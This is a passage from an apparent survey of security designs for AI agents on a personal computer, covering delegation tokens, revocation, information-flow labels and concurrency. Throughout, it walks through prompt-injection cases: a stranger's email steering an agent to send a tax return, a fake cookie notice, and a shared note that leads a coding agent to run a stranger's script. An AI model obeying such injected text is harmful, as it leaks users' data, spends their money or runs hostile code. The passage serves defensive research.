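At 14:07, Ana becomes suspicious and revokes the assistant's token, and the service marks its id as revoked. At 14:08, the sub-agent tries to read the calendar again. Its token has a correct code and two minutes left, but it begins with the revoked id, so the service refuses it. The service also refuses every other token made from the assistant's. To let Ana stop only this sub-agent, the runtime would have needed to add a caveat with a separate delegation number that the service could cancel.

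A macaroon doesn't track spending. If the assistant gives two shopping sub-agents €150 each, neither token exceeds the €200 limit, but together they could spend €300. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two agents that may each buy one item. They propose a shared record of the remaining amount. Before each purchase, the system checks that amount and reserves part of it in one indivisible step. After a timeout, the system should keep the reservation until it has confirmed whether the order went through, because the shop may already have completed it.

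Anyone who copies a macaroon can also use it, so the runtime should keep it out of the model's context. Some service must also be able to interpret each caveat. If the calendar company offers a single login for all of Ana's calendars, the token service must apply the finer limits before it forwards a request. In Zhou and Zhang's example of a system without such limits, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system translates this into a general permission to send mail. The mail server then correctly accepts the credential when the agent writes to Bob.

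Madden also warns that macaroons have no formal standard, and that many people dislike the library that serves as one in practice.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a prototype that uses macaroons to delegate permissions among a company's agents. Each agent adds its identity and a list of the permissions it is passing on. A central service accepts a request only if the action is on every list and the user and every agent in the chain are allowed to perform it. If an agent fails to add its list, the service refuses the request, which is safer than giving the next agent broad access.

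Adding a restriction to a macaroon took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for a common standard in which agents ask a central server for each new token. However, a whole request took 10.8 seconds on average over ten runs, and the models accounted for about 10 seconds of that, so speed is a weak reason to choose macaroons for one laptop. A better reason is that each parent can restrict a token locally and no child can lift the restriction.

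The prototype's tokens also contain the user's original request and the instructions that agents gave each other, which makes attribution easier. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a record of delegation should lead back to a person and include what they authorised and under what conditions.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Cancelling everything below a parent is simple when each sub-agent has only one parent. But suppose the assistant and the mail agent both let the same sub-agent read Ana's Work calendar. If she withdraws the mail agent's delegation, the sub-agent should still be able to read the calendar for the assistant.

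Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted roots, in this case Ana. They define the agents that should lose a permission when someone withdraws the delegation e:

```
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have an unbroken chain of delegations from Ana for that permission. The formula gives the agents that had such a chain before the withdrawal but not after it. The sub-agent stays active because it still has a chain through the assistant.

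On one laptop, separate macaroons could produce the same result, since the sub-agent would hold one token from each parent. VERA adds signed records that let services at different companies check who has lost authority without asking a central server.

Liu and colleagues built VERA in Python, replayed 500 runs of small workflows made with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents, and simulated 1,960 withdrawals. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another parent, VERA always kept the agent active, while cancelling the whole subtree always stopped it. Searching for affected agents within only one company missed some of them in all 880 cases where they crossed into another company's systems.

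VERA scored perfectly partly because the researchers measured every method against VERA's own formula. The simpler methods' failures are more informative. Cancelling the subtree gave the intended result in only 35.7% of withdrawals. The workflows were controlled tests, so these results don't measure how often the problem would arise on people's computers.

Another error occurs when a runtime checks simultaneous withdrawals separately. If Ana withdraws the assistant's and the mail agent's delegations together, each check shows that the sub-agent still has the other parent, so the runtime leaves it running. In random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

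VERA doesn't determine how quickly news of a withdrawal spreads. It also assumes that one surviving delegation is enough, which would be wrong if Ana thinks a stranger has hijacked the sub-agent itself. She needs one control for withdrawing a delegation and another for stopping an agent regardless of who delegated to it.

Zhou and Zhang's survey describes other approaches. MiniScope cancels all session tokens that depend on a permission the user has withdrawn. SAGA checks that a token is still valid and limits how many requests an agent can make with it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) records a session's earlier actions and remaining budgets so that the system can reject forbidden combinations of actions. Muruaga has published a reference implementation and his evaluation code. According to the survey, his result about combined actions holds only if the restrictions are adequate and the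 system decides on requests one at a time.

Revocation also has to cover work in progress. Sharma and Shah propose that ending an agent should cancel its unfinished tool calls, revoke the tokens it delegated, close its sessions and add a final entry to the log. Some services, however, can't cancel a request. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking permission after a timeout prevents a second purchase but leaves it unclear whether the first one went through. A refund may repair an unwanted purchase, but if a stranger has read Ana's tax return, nothing can undo the disclosure.

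### Proposals for a whole operating layer

Some researchers want the operating system, or a mandatory layer above it, to handle all delegation. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent start a sub-agent through a system call. The layer would check that the requested capabilities lie within the parent's, limit the depth of the delegation chain, and issue the sub-agent an identity that expires no later than the parent's. Agents wouldn't hold the private keys behind these identities, so a hijacked agent couldn't sign itself a better identity.

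AgentKernel would also turn an agent's capabilities into a list of permitted files and network addresses before running a tool. The operating system's kernel would enforce the list on the tool and every process it starts, as the sandboxes of coding agents already do.

The design applies the intersection rule even to an agent's skills, so an agent with several skills would have only the permissions that all of them share. Taken literally, this would stop an agent with one skill for reading calendars and another for sending mail from doing either. Intersection makes sense along a chain of actors, where each should be able to veto an action, but not for tools that an agent uses side by side. Revoking a parent would also cancel its whole subtree, which VERA's tests suggest is too broad when agents share a helper.

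Zou and colleagues support their design with a security argument and a comparison with other systems. They list no experiments among their contributions.

*AgenticOS*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly engineers at Tencent, would remove an agent's direct access to general system calls. Before starting, each agent would need a manifest, a structured declaration of the data, tools, network addresses and outputs its task requires. The system would then create only the functions that the manifest covers, so an agent with no declared network access would have no function for opening a connection. Each capability token would be tied to one agent, manifest, chain of requests and budget, so another task couldn't reuse it. A gateway would hold passwords and keys.

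A manifest could let Ana's mail agent draft replies but require her confirmation before it sends one. This is also an architecture proposal, and it doesn't specify which isolation technology to use. It assumes that manifests come from a trusted source, so it doesn't settle who should write Ana's.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) focus more on the decision to delegate than on the token that carries the delegated authority. They argue that delegating a task also involves transferring authority and responsibility, and that the right limits depend on the task. For example, they would apply stricter controls to sending an email than to drafting one, because sending is irreversible. They would also demand more trust or oversight when the result is hard to check.

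They warn that long delegation chains make misunderstandings worse, because an agent may carry out any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule, then pass the same misunderstanding to the next agent. They propose that agents recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person. This could catch mistakes that checking a token would miss, such as a properly authorised request that makes no sense. But it relies on a model's judgement, so it should supplement the enforced limits.

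### Choosing how much to delegate

Attenuation stops authority from growing along a chain, but it doesn't determine how much a parent should pass on. The assistant could have given its calendar sub-agent write access to every calendar and the full €200, and the token would have been just as valid. If a model decides how much to pass on after reading a stranger's email, the email can influence that decision, perhaps by claiming that the scheduling tool needs full access. Later checks wouldn't catch the mistake, because they only enforce the limits written in the token.

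One reply is that people should set the outer limits in advance. In *Accountable partial understanding*, choosing which actions need review and which an agent may never delegate is a security decision for accountable people. The agent works within the resulting policy but doesn't write it. A company can employ someone to write the policy, but Ana can't be expected to write one herself. She would depend on defaults from the developer or the operating system, such as a rule that sub-agents get no money to spend unless she has asked to buy something. Such defaults could prevent the worst mistakes, but they can't determine which calendar a particular task needs.

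The system can also choose the permissions for a task before any agent reads a stranger's text. In CAPMAS, a small model compares the user's request with descriptions of the available operations and selects a limited number of the closest matches. Agents can narrow that selection later but can't widen it. On two datasets that pair requests with the operations they need, the selection included every needed operation about 91% of the time. It also left out more than 99.5% of the permissions an agent with the user's full access would have had. The datasets contain up to 3,176 permissions, so at most about 16 remained.

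These results are encouraging, particularly because CAPMAS missed every needed permission in only 2.1% of cases, compared with 53.0% for a general language model. But roughly one task in eleven would still lack a permission it needs, and the agent would then either fail or show the user another permission prompt. Like Apple's proposed broker, the method also depends on a reasonably clear request.

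Agents sometimes can't know what access they need until they have started exploring. Zhou and Zhang suggest separating decisions within an existing grant from decisions that expand it. If Ana has allowed the assistant to send a report to her contact at a partner company, a trusted directory may establish that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a new recipient, which requires approval from someone entitled to give it. The assistant could also start with limited access for exploring, then separately request the access required for its plan.

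Before asking for more access, an agent should look for a plan that works with the access it has. As Zhou and Zhang explain, a system can grant exactly what a plan requires and still grant too much, if a different plan would have required less. The calendar sub-agent only had to find a free hour. If the token service had returned the busy times without titles or descriptions, the sub-agent could have done its job without seeing the text hidden in the invitation.

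Many tasks require reading what strangers write, and a narrow token only partly limits the consequences. Suppose the sub-agent can't spend anything but tells the assistant that Ana must pay €150 to keep her meeting room. The assistant still has €200 and may make the payment with its own valid token. The sub-agent's authority therefore includes whatever it can persuade the assistant to do, even though it was given only a small part of the assistant's permissions.

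## Data labels: restricting an agent after it reads untrusted content

Ana's assistant could pay for the meeting room because its token still let it spend €200 after it read the sub-agent's report. Most of the controls described so far also fix an agent's authority in advance, when the user installs it, a session starts or a parent issues a token, but the risk changes while the agent works. When Ana's mail agent has read only her request, its next action is either what she wanted or the model's mistake. Once it has read the stranger's email, its next action may be what the stranger wanted. The program, account and permissions are the same, so any trust level fixed at installation will be too strict before the agent reads the email or too permissive afterwards.

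In information-flow control, software labels everything the agent reads, combines the labels when data are mixed, and checks them before each action.

### Integrity and confidentiality

An integrity label records whether someone untrustworthy could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, and can express confidentiality as a list of permitted readers.

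Both ideas come from computer security research of the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US military, protects secrets. A program may not read data above its clearance, or write to a place below its clearance, where others could read those secrets. Biba's 1977 model reverses these rules to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, or change data more trustworthy than itself. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that prompt injection violates Biba's rule on reading.

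Applied strictly, that rule would stop a mail agent from reading mail. Biba also described an alternative that lets a program read less trustworthy data but lowers the program's own level when it does. Another option is to split the agent so that one model reads the mail and a different one decides what to do.

When software mixes two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

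```
integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted
readers(x, y)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Costa and colleagues give each answer from a language model the combined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.

### The tax return with labels

Suppose Ana's mail agent labels data this way. It reads her question and the stranger's email, then follows an instruction in the email to read her tax return.

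| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's question | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | Ana and the stranger |
| The tax return | Trusted | Ana and her accountant |
| The agent's context after reading all three | Untrusted | Ana |

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The action rule allows a consequential tool call, such as sending mail, only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. The disclosure rule lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

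The model now produces a call to send the tax return to the stranger. The action rule blocks it because the context includes the stranger's email. The disclosure rule would also block it, because the stranger isn't one of the file's permitted readers. Claiming to be from the accountant's office doesn't help the stranger, as long as the label comes from the address the mail server authenticated and not from the signature at the bottom of the email.

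Next, the agent tries to tell a client that Friday at three still suits Ana. Both rules block this harmless message, because the client's email is untrusted too and the context now contains a tax return that the client may not read. Starting again with an empty context would satisfy the disclosure rule but not the action rule. A request emailed by the real accountant would also be blocked, since emailed requests are untrusted even when they are genuine.

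Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a more practical sample policy, written for sending Teams messages. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the content, and otherwise asks the user. With a fresh context for each email, Ana's agent could answer the client and send the accountant the tax return without asking. It would ask her one question, about the stranger, which is close to the meaningful consent her agents' builders wanted. In exchange, she loses some integrity protection, because a client's email could still make the agent promise a discount.

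### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which splits the agent into two models, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks a policy at each tool call.

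For Ana's question about whether anything needs attention, the program might look like this:

```
for mail in read_unread_mail():
    if quarantined_model("Does this need a reply?", mail):
        show_to_ana(mail.sender, mail.subject)
```

No line in the program opens a file or sends anything. The stranger can influence whether his email appears in Ana's list, but he can't add a step to the program. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

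If Ana had asked the agent to answer anything urgent, the program would need a line that sends mail, and the stranger could try to influence what it sends and to whom. The interpreter's record of each value's origin would show that the recipient and the choice of attachment came from the stranger's email, and a suitable policy would block the call.

CaMeL's main weakness is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It can't write a program for "do the tasks in my accountant's email", because the tasks are described only in the email.

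### FIDES: tracking labels during the task

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time and keeps a current label for the context. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, for example to forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable's contents, with the answer limited to a fixed form such as yes or no. If neither is enough, the planning model can read the contents itself, but this makes the context untrusted, and the action rule blocks consequential calls from then on.

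Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The figures below are for GPT-4o. Task completion was measured without attacks and is the unweighted average across the four environments. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
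|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 152 |
| Labels and policies, but no hidden variables | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with its policies switched off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | 50% | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With the policies off, a stronger model, o1, came within 6.3% of an undefended agent. The policies cause other failures, and will with any model. For example, many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the action rule is meant to prevent.

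The result of zero successful attacks depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and nobody has such a list for a real mailbox. But if the labels are right, rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. The classifiers and reviewing models in coding agents can't guarantee this protection against rewording.

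Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one task, the agent had to change a bank password if it found a suspicious payment. FIDES had hidden the payments' descriptions, so the model picked out a large payment, called it suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

The restricted answers are more controversial. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may accept a yes or no from untrusted text because a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack. Zhou and Zhang object with the example of asking a source whether a confidential draft has approval for external release, where a one-bit "yes" is enough to release the draft. Their objection seems right, because the source may not be entitled to answer that question, however short its answer is.

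FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Preventing this would block nearly all useful work once the agent had read anything private.

### Screens have no labels

A mail tool returns the sender, subject and body as separate fields, so software can label each one. Screen automation returns a screenshot in which the mail app's buttons and the text of a stranger's email are all pixels, with no separate fields to label. Software also can't determine what an action will do from a click alone, or from a tap on Android's virtual screen.

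*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to screens and leaves out its data policies for this reason. The planner never sees the screen, so it must write instructions in advance for every situation it can foresee. Its plans average 213 lines of code, compared with 52 in AgentDojo.

OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the protected version solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. The paper's claim that the protected version retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on five attempts, but a laptop user would usually want the first one to work. In a comparison using a smaller model, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) as the undefended agent. A version based on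 FIDES had comparable success but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step.

An attacker can still choose which of the plan's steps the agent takes. Plans often include closing a cookie notice if one appears, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Asking a second model to check the screen didn't reliably prevent this.

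Seip and colleagues recover some labels from the accessibility tree, the description of the screen that an operating system provides for screen readers. Their agent, SA-CUA, first hides the contents of every page and app window from the planning model, then reveals parts that only the site's operator or the app's developer could have written, such as menu items. The model that proposes the rules for what to reveal sees the page's structure but not its text, so a stranger can't write a post that persuades the model to trust it. On 160 screens that the researchers had labelled by hand, SA-CUA revealed none of the free text that outsiders could influence. It also hid 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules.

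SA-CUA can also endorse a value, which means relabelling it as trusted after a check that the value couldn't influence. If Ana's agent finds her accountant's address in an email, it can compare the address with her contacts and endorse it only if it matches exactly, so a lookalike address would fail.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL. These are their results with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

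| Agent | Attacks that succeeded at least once in three runs | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| CaMeL for screens | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

The attack columns cover 65 tasks in which the injection was presented as a necessary step, and the last column covers only 36 tasks. The researchers tested CaMeL, a competing system, in their own setup, so it might do better with more tuning. With another model, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. SA-CUA also protects only integrity, so it could still disclose something private by mistake, for example in a public post.

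They also tested ten of their hardest attacks on Claude models with the usual safeguards but no labels. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to someone whose address resembled a colleague's, much as Ana's agent sent the tax return. Ten cases are too few to show that a strong model makes labels unnecessary. But SA-CUA completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, and few people would accept that for every task. Labels are easier to justify for irreversible actions, such as making payments and sending files.

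### Writing the labels and limiting their spread

Someone has to choose the labels. According to Microsoft, connecting a new MCP server to its experimental labelling gateway requires someone to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a policy. As a shortcut, software can derive cautious labels from the tool descriptions that MCP already supports, for instance by treating anything from the open internet as untrusted.

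Simple labels can be wrong. GitHub's MCP server can label everything in a private repository as trusted, but Ana's private project may contain a package written by a stranger. The policy check would then treat that package as trusted. Confidentiality is even harder to label on a laptop, because a file's access list names accounts on that machine and has no entry for outside people such as her accountant.

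Labels also spread as an agent reads, so after a morning's work, a long-running agent's context may be untrusted and only Ana may be allowed to read the result. One remedy is to give risky reading to a sub-agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted data, but the runtime restricts how it can use them. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which uses separate channels between agents for trusted instructions and data from tools. The calendar sub-agent's claim about a €150 fee would then reach Ana's assistant as data from an invitation, and a policy could block the payment. Zhou and Zhang also describe Prudentia, in which the agent takes the policies into account when planning, so that fewer of its actions are refused.

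Labels must also persist between tasks, because an agent may save a stranger's instruction in its notes and read it the next day. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach of planning before reading to agents that handle a series of requests, and adds a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on earlier results.

### Labels in operating systems

None of the Apple, Microsoft and Google agent controls described earlier labels the data an agent reads and then restricts the agent accordingly. Windows integrity levels are related, since by default they stop a process at a lower level from changing files at a higher one. But a process doesn't drop to a lower level when it reads a stranger's email. Windows and macOS also mark files downloaded from the internet, mainly to warn the user before opening them, but the mark isn't kept when an agent reads a file's text into its context.

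Zhao and colleagues propose AgenticOS, an operating system in which a trusted layer would label each input by its source. Before releasing any output, the layer would check the labels and then block the output, remove parts of it or ask a person.

The versions developers can try are in agent software. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent also has experimental support, with built-in policies for selected GitHub tools. Microsoft wants an agreed way for MCP to carry labels, so that tools and agents from different companies could exchange them.

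Until then, a label usually lasts only as long as the data stay inside one developer's software. If Ana's mail agent copies a sentence from the stranger's email into a note in the project folder, the kernel records a new file that belongs to Ana. The coding agent, from another company, opens the note and finds nothing to show that a stranger wrote part of it.

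## Several agents and a person sharing one machine

The coding agent can read the stranger's sentence because it shares a disk with the mail agent. Ana and her agents share much more than a disk. She may be writing a letter while the assistant fills in a travel form on the same desktop, the mail agent sorts her messages, the coding agent works on a client's web shop and its sub-agent runs the tests. Even if each has only the permissions it needs, one can mislead or block another, or see information meant for another.

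Computer scientists call this problem concurrency. Activities overlap in time and use the same things, so the result can depend on which step happens first. The same agents may work correctly one day and ruin a file the next.

### Keyboard, pointer, screen and clipboard

An ordinary desktop sends keystrokes only to the window with keyboard focus. If the assistant brings the travel form to the front while Ana is typing, the rest of her sentence goes into the form. If she clicks back on her letter, the assistant may type her passport number into it.

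A screenshot may not show which window has focus, so *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models follow changes on a desktop, treats focus, selected text and the clipboard as hidden state. Ana or another agent may also have done several things between two screenshots, so an assistant that finds its form closed can't tell whether its own action closed it.

Screen automation is also slow. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click. In that time, another window can open over the button, by accident or because a malicious program put it there. Just before each click, Xu's defence checks whether the screen or the list of windows has changed since the screenshot. It stopped all 180 staged attacks that used such windows, with no false alarms and a delay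 of under 0.1 seconds. It missed nearly all attacks that changed what a web page would do without changing how it looked. It may also stop many harmless clicks on a desktop where Ana is working, because her typing keeps changing the screen.

An agent can sometimes correct a click instead of cancelling it. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had a model click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, the model always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position. It always hit when the software updated the position just before the click, although the model was no faster. Such a correction is safe only if the target is still the same thing. If Ana has since opened a different draft, an updated click on "Send" would send the wrong message.

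The clipboard causes similar trouble. Programs in a desktop session can often read whatever Ana copies, including a password. If she copies an account number and an agent copies a client's address before she pastes, she will paste the address instead. A malicious program could substitute another account number. The runtime can avoid some of this by passing text directly to an app. Where the operating system allows it, the runtime can also capture only the window its agent is using, so that Ana's letter doesn't appear in the agent's screenshots.

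Separate sessions or virtual displays remove most of these conflicts, but actors in the same one can still interfere with each other. All actors usually still share files and accounts.

### Two agents and one price list

Suppose the web shop has a price list that the assistant and the coding agent may both edit. Both runtimes let agents change a draft freely but require Ana's approval to change a published list.

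| Time | What happens | The file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assistant reads the list. Its runtime sees a draft and allows the edit. | Version 7, draft |
| 10:00:05 | The coding agent reads the list. | Version 7, draft |
| 10:00:20 | The coding agent corrects the tax rates and, as Ana asked, publishes the list. | Version 8, published |
| 10:00:45 | The assistant's model finishes the new prices. Its runtime saves a whole file based on version 7. | Version 9, draft |

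The tax corrections are gone, and the assistant has changed a published list without asking. The kernel allowed this because both agents had permission to write to the file. The runtime did check its rule, but the result was 45 seconds old.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong looked for it in *Mind the Gap* (2025), using 66 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. In 56 of them, an agent relied on something that could change between two of its steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, counted only two papers on the subject.

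A lock would have prevented the damage. The assistant would have reserved the file before reading it, and the coding agent would have waited until 10:00:45, then corrected and published the new list. But file locks on macOS and Linux usually bind only programs that request them, and Ana's text editor might not. The assistant also holds the lock while its model runs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locks on ten sets of conflicting tasks. Agents deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked, 0.81 times per trial. They finished only 4% faster than agents running one after another.

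With private copies, each agent edits its own version and software merges the versions at the end. Many coding agents do this with Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. If the assistant changed only prices and the coding agent changed only tax rates and the word "draft", Git could merge the two versions without reporting a conflict. The merged list would then be published with prices Ana never approved, unless the runtime repeated its permission check after the merge.

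A transaction either takes effect completely, on data that nobody has changed in the meantime, or has no effect. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that applies part of this idea to code. Every file has a version number, and an agent must state which version it read when it tries to write. If the assistant's prices came from version 7 and the file is now at version 8, STORM would refuse the write and return version 8 with a list of the differences. It also refuses a write if any other file the agent has read has since changed. The refused agent gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

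STORM checks versions but not permissions. For Ana's price list, the runtime would also have to repeat its permission check in the same indivisible step as the write. The runtime would then find on the assistant's second attempt that the list had been published, and ask Ana.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with private copies on a set of programming projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using private copies passed 63.8% of a project's tests on average, a single agent passed 66.4%, and agents using STORM passed 82.5%. With the other two models, a single agent had a higher average than STORM, although STORM passed more tests in total. Adding agents therefore doesn't always improve results, even when they coordinate well.

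Refusing a write also forces the agent to repeat work. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a classical version of this method, which restarts the whole task after a conflict, was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Their system, CoAgent, instead notifies an agent of what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens and came within 5% of the same correctness. Agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials.

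CoAgent relies on each agent to judge whether a change matters, and a cheap model got this wrong in 5% of trials. It also needs a way to undo each action, but a sent email can't be undone. This approach is reasonable among cooperating agents but a poor basis for a permission check, because a hijacked agent can decide that the change doesn't matter.

Lilienthal and Hong tried to shorten the gap by combining the check and the action in one tool. In a simulated Slack environment, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With two other defences added, the share of runs containing such a flaw fell only from 12% to 8%, partly because their software recognised few of the risky combinations. A shorter gap makes accidents rarer, but stopping an attacker who can choose when to act requires making the check and the action inseparable.

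Giving each agent different files to change doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, an agent repaired online services that were running a faulty version of a program, while another agent made a test copy of one of them. The copying agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the repairing agent had listed the services before the copy existed. The agents never changed the same object, and both reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version.

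### Branching and committing files

Sometimes agents try different solutions to the same problem instead of dividing up the work. The coding agent might start three sub-agents to fix the same bug in different ways and keep whichever fix passes the tests. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system designed for this. Each sub-agent gets a branch that looks like a full copy of the project, but BranchFS copies a file only when the sub-agent changes it. When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies its changes to the project and invalidates the other branches.

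On a small computer with 8 GB of memory, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took about 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. Large file reads ran at 19% of normal speed, or 82% in a faster mode. A model usually takes far longer to choose its next step than any of these operations take, so the delays would hardly matter.

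BranchFS suits the three bug fixes much better than the price list, where the assistant and the coding agent were doing different jobs and "first commit wins" would discard one agent's work. The original folder is also read-only while branches exist, so Ana couldn't edit her own project until the sub-agents had finished. Discarding a branch restores files but doesn't recall a message or cancel an order. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux system call, branch(), that would start and stop all the processes in a branch together, but they haven't built it.

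### Shared storage as a channel

Version checks prevent agents from overwriting one another's work. They don't prevent one agent from influencing another through a perfectly valid file.

Suppose Ana gives the mail agent and the coding agent separate accounts, with one shared folder for notes. The mail agent can read mail and write notes, but can't run programs. The coding agent can run programs and read notes, but can't open her mail.

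1. A stranger's email claims that the web shop now needs a particular set-up script.
2. The mail agent saves this as a note about the project. The operating system allows it, because the agent may write notes.
3. The next morning, the coding agent's runtime loads the notes into the model's context as guidance. The operating system allows this too, because the agent may read notes.
4. The coding agent downloads the script and runs it, as its permissions allow.

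A stranger's program is now running on Ana's laptop, although no single agent was allowed both to read mail from strangers and to run programs. The permission checks missed the harm because each covered only one step, and the harm came from all the steps combined.

The separate accounts help a little, because the operating system records the mail agent as the owner of any note it creates, and a runtime could refuse to treat that note as instructions. But if the mail agent adds a line to a note that Ana created, Ana is still recorded as the owner. Instruction files therefore need to be somewhere that only Ana can write, and the runtime should present everything else as data. Under the label rules described earlier, the coding agent could still read the note but would then lose the right to run programs. Alternatively, the mail agent could pass on only fixed fields, such as a client's name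 and a deadline.

Existing agents often lack these protections. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that notes an agent writes load as instructions in later sessions without first being checked. Every task can read every note, and a note saved at user level loads in every project. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and the three similar agents all keep their identity and the user's preferences in text files that guide the model, so anything that can edit those files can change how the agent behaves. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found that in some systems, worker agents could change files that the agent directing them later loaded as trusted settings. An agent can also affect other programs through system-wide settings, for example by changing the laptop's network proxy to redirect the traffic of every program that uses it.

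Agents can use such a channel even when nobody intended one. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave four agents access to a store for temporary notes without describing it as shared. They found and used one another's results within 20 steps. The agents may have been writing notes for themselves rather than trying to communicate. Under one set of instructions, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 simulated worlds where other agents could read it and in all 50 where they couldn't. But an accidental channel carries a stranger's instruction just as well as a deliberate one. The study recommends separate storage for each agent unless sharing is intended, and a log of who wrote what.

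When agents need to share memory, the rules can be too coarse. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a working system in which only agents at a high trust level may pass memories to others. It argues that passing memories within a group should require no more trust than writing to the group's memory. That would be convenient, and it seems safe when the agents have read the same kinds of material. But Ana's mail agent and coding agent could have the same nominal trust level even though only the mail agent reads strangers' mail. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offers a useful minimum rule: writing something to shared memory should never widen the set of actors or tasks it can reach without anyone noticing.

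Sharma and Shah propose giving each agent its own memory area and recording consent and authorship for every shared entry. Zou and colleagues propose that AgentKernel track the origin and trustworthiness of each stored item. Either design would have let the coding agent's runtime check where the set-up note came from.

### Credential brokers

Agents also share logins. If Ana's mail password is in a file that her account can read, any agent running under her account can copy it and use it later from another computer.

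A credential broker holds the secret and makes requests on an agent's behalf. The mail agent asks the broker to send a reply and provides the recipient and text. The broker identifies the agent, checks its rules, adds the login, contacts the mail server and returns the result without the login. The token service in the calendar example worked this way, as does the proxy that fills in masked tokens for Claude Code. An older example is ssh-agent, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. It holds a private key and signs login requests without giving the key to the program that asks.

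The agent can't leak the password because it never has it. Ana can also cut off one agent at the broker without changing the password for the others. The broker can record which agent made each request, even if the mail server records only Ana's name.

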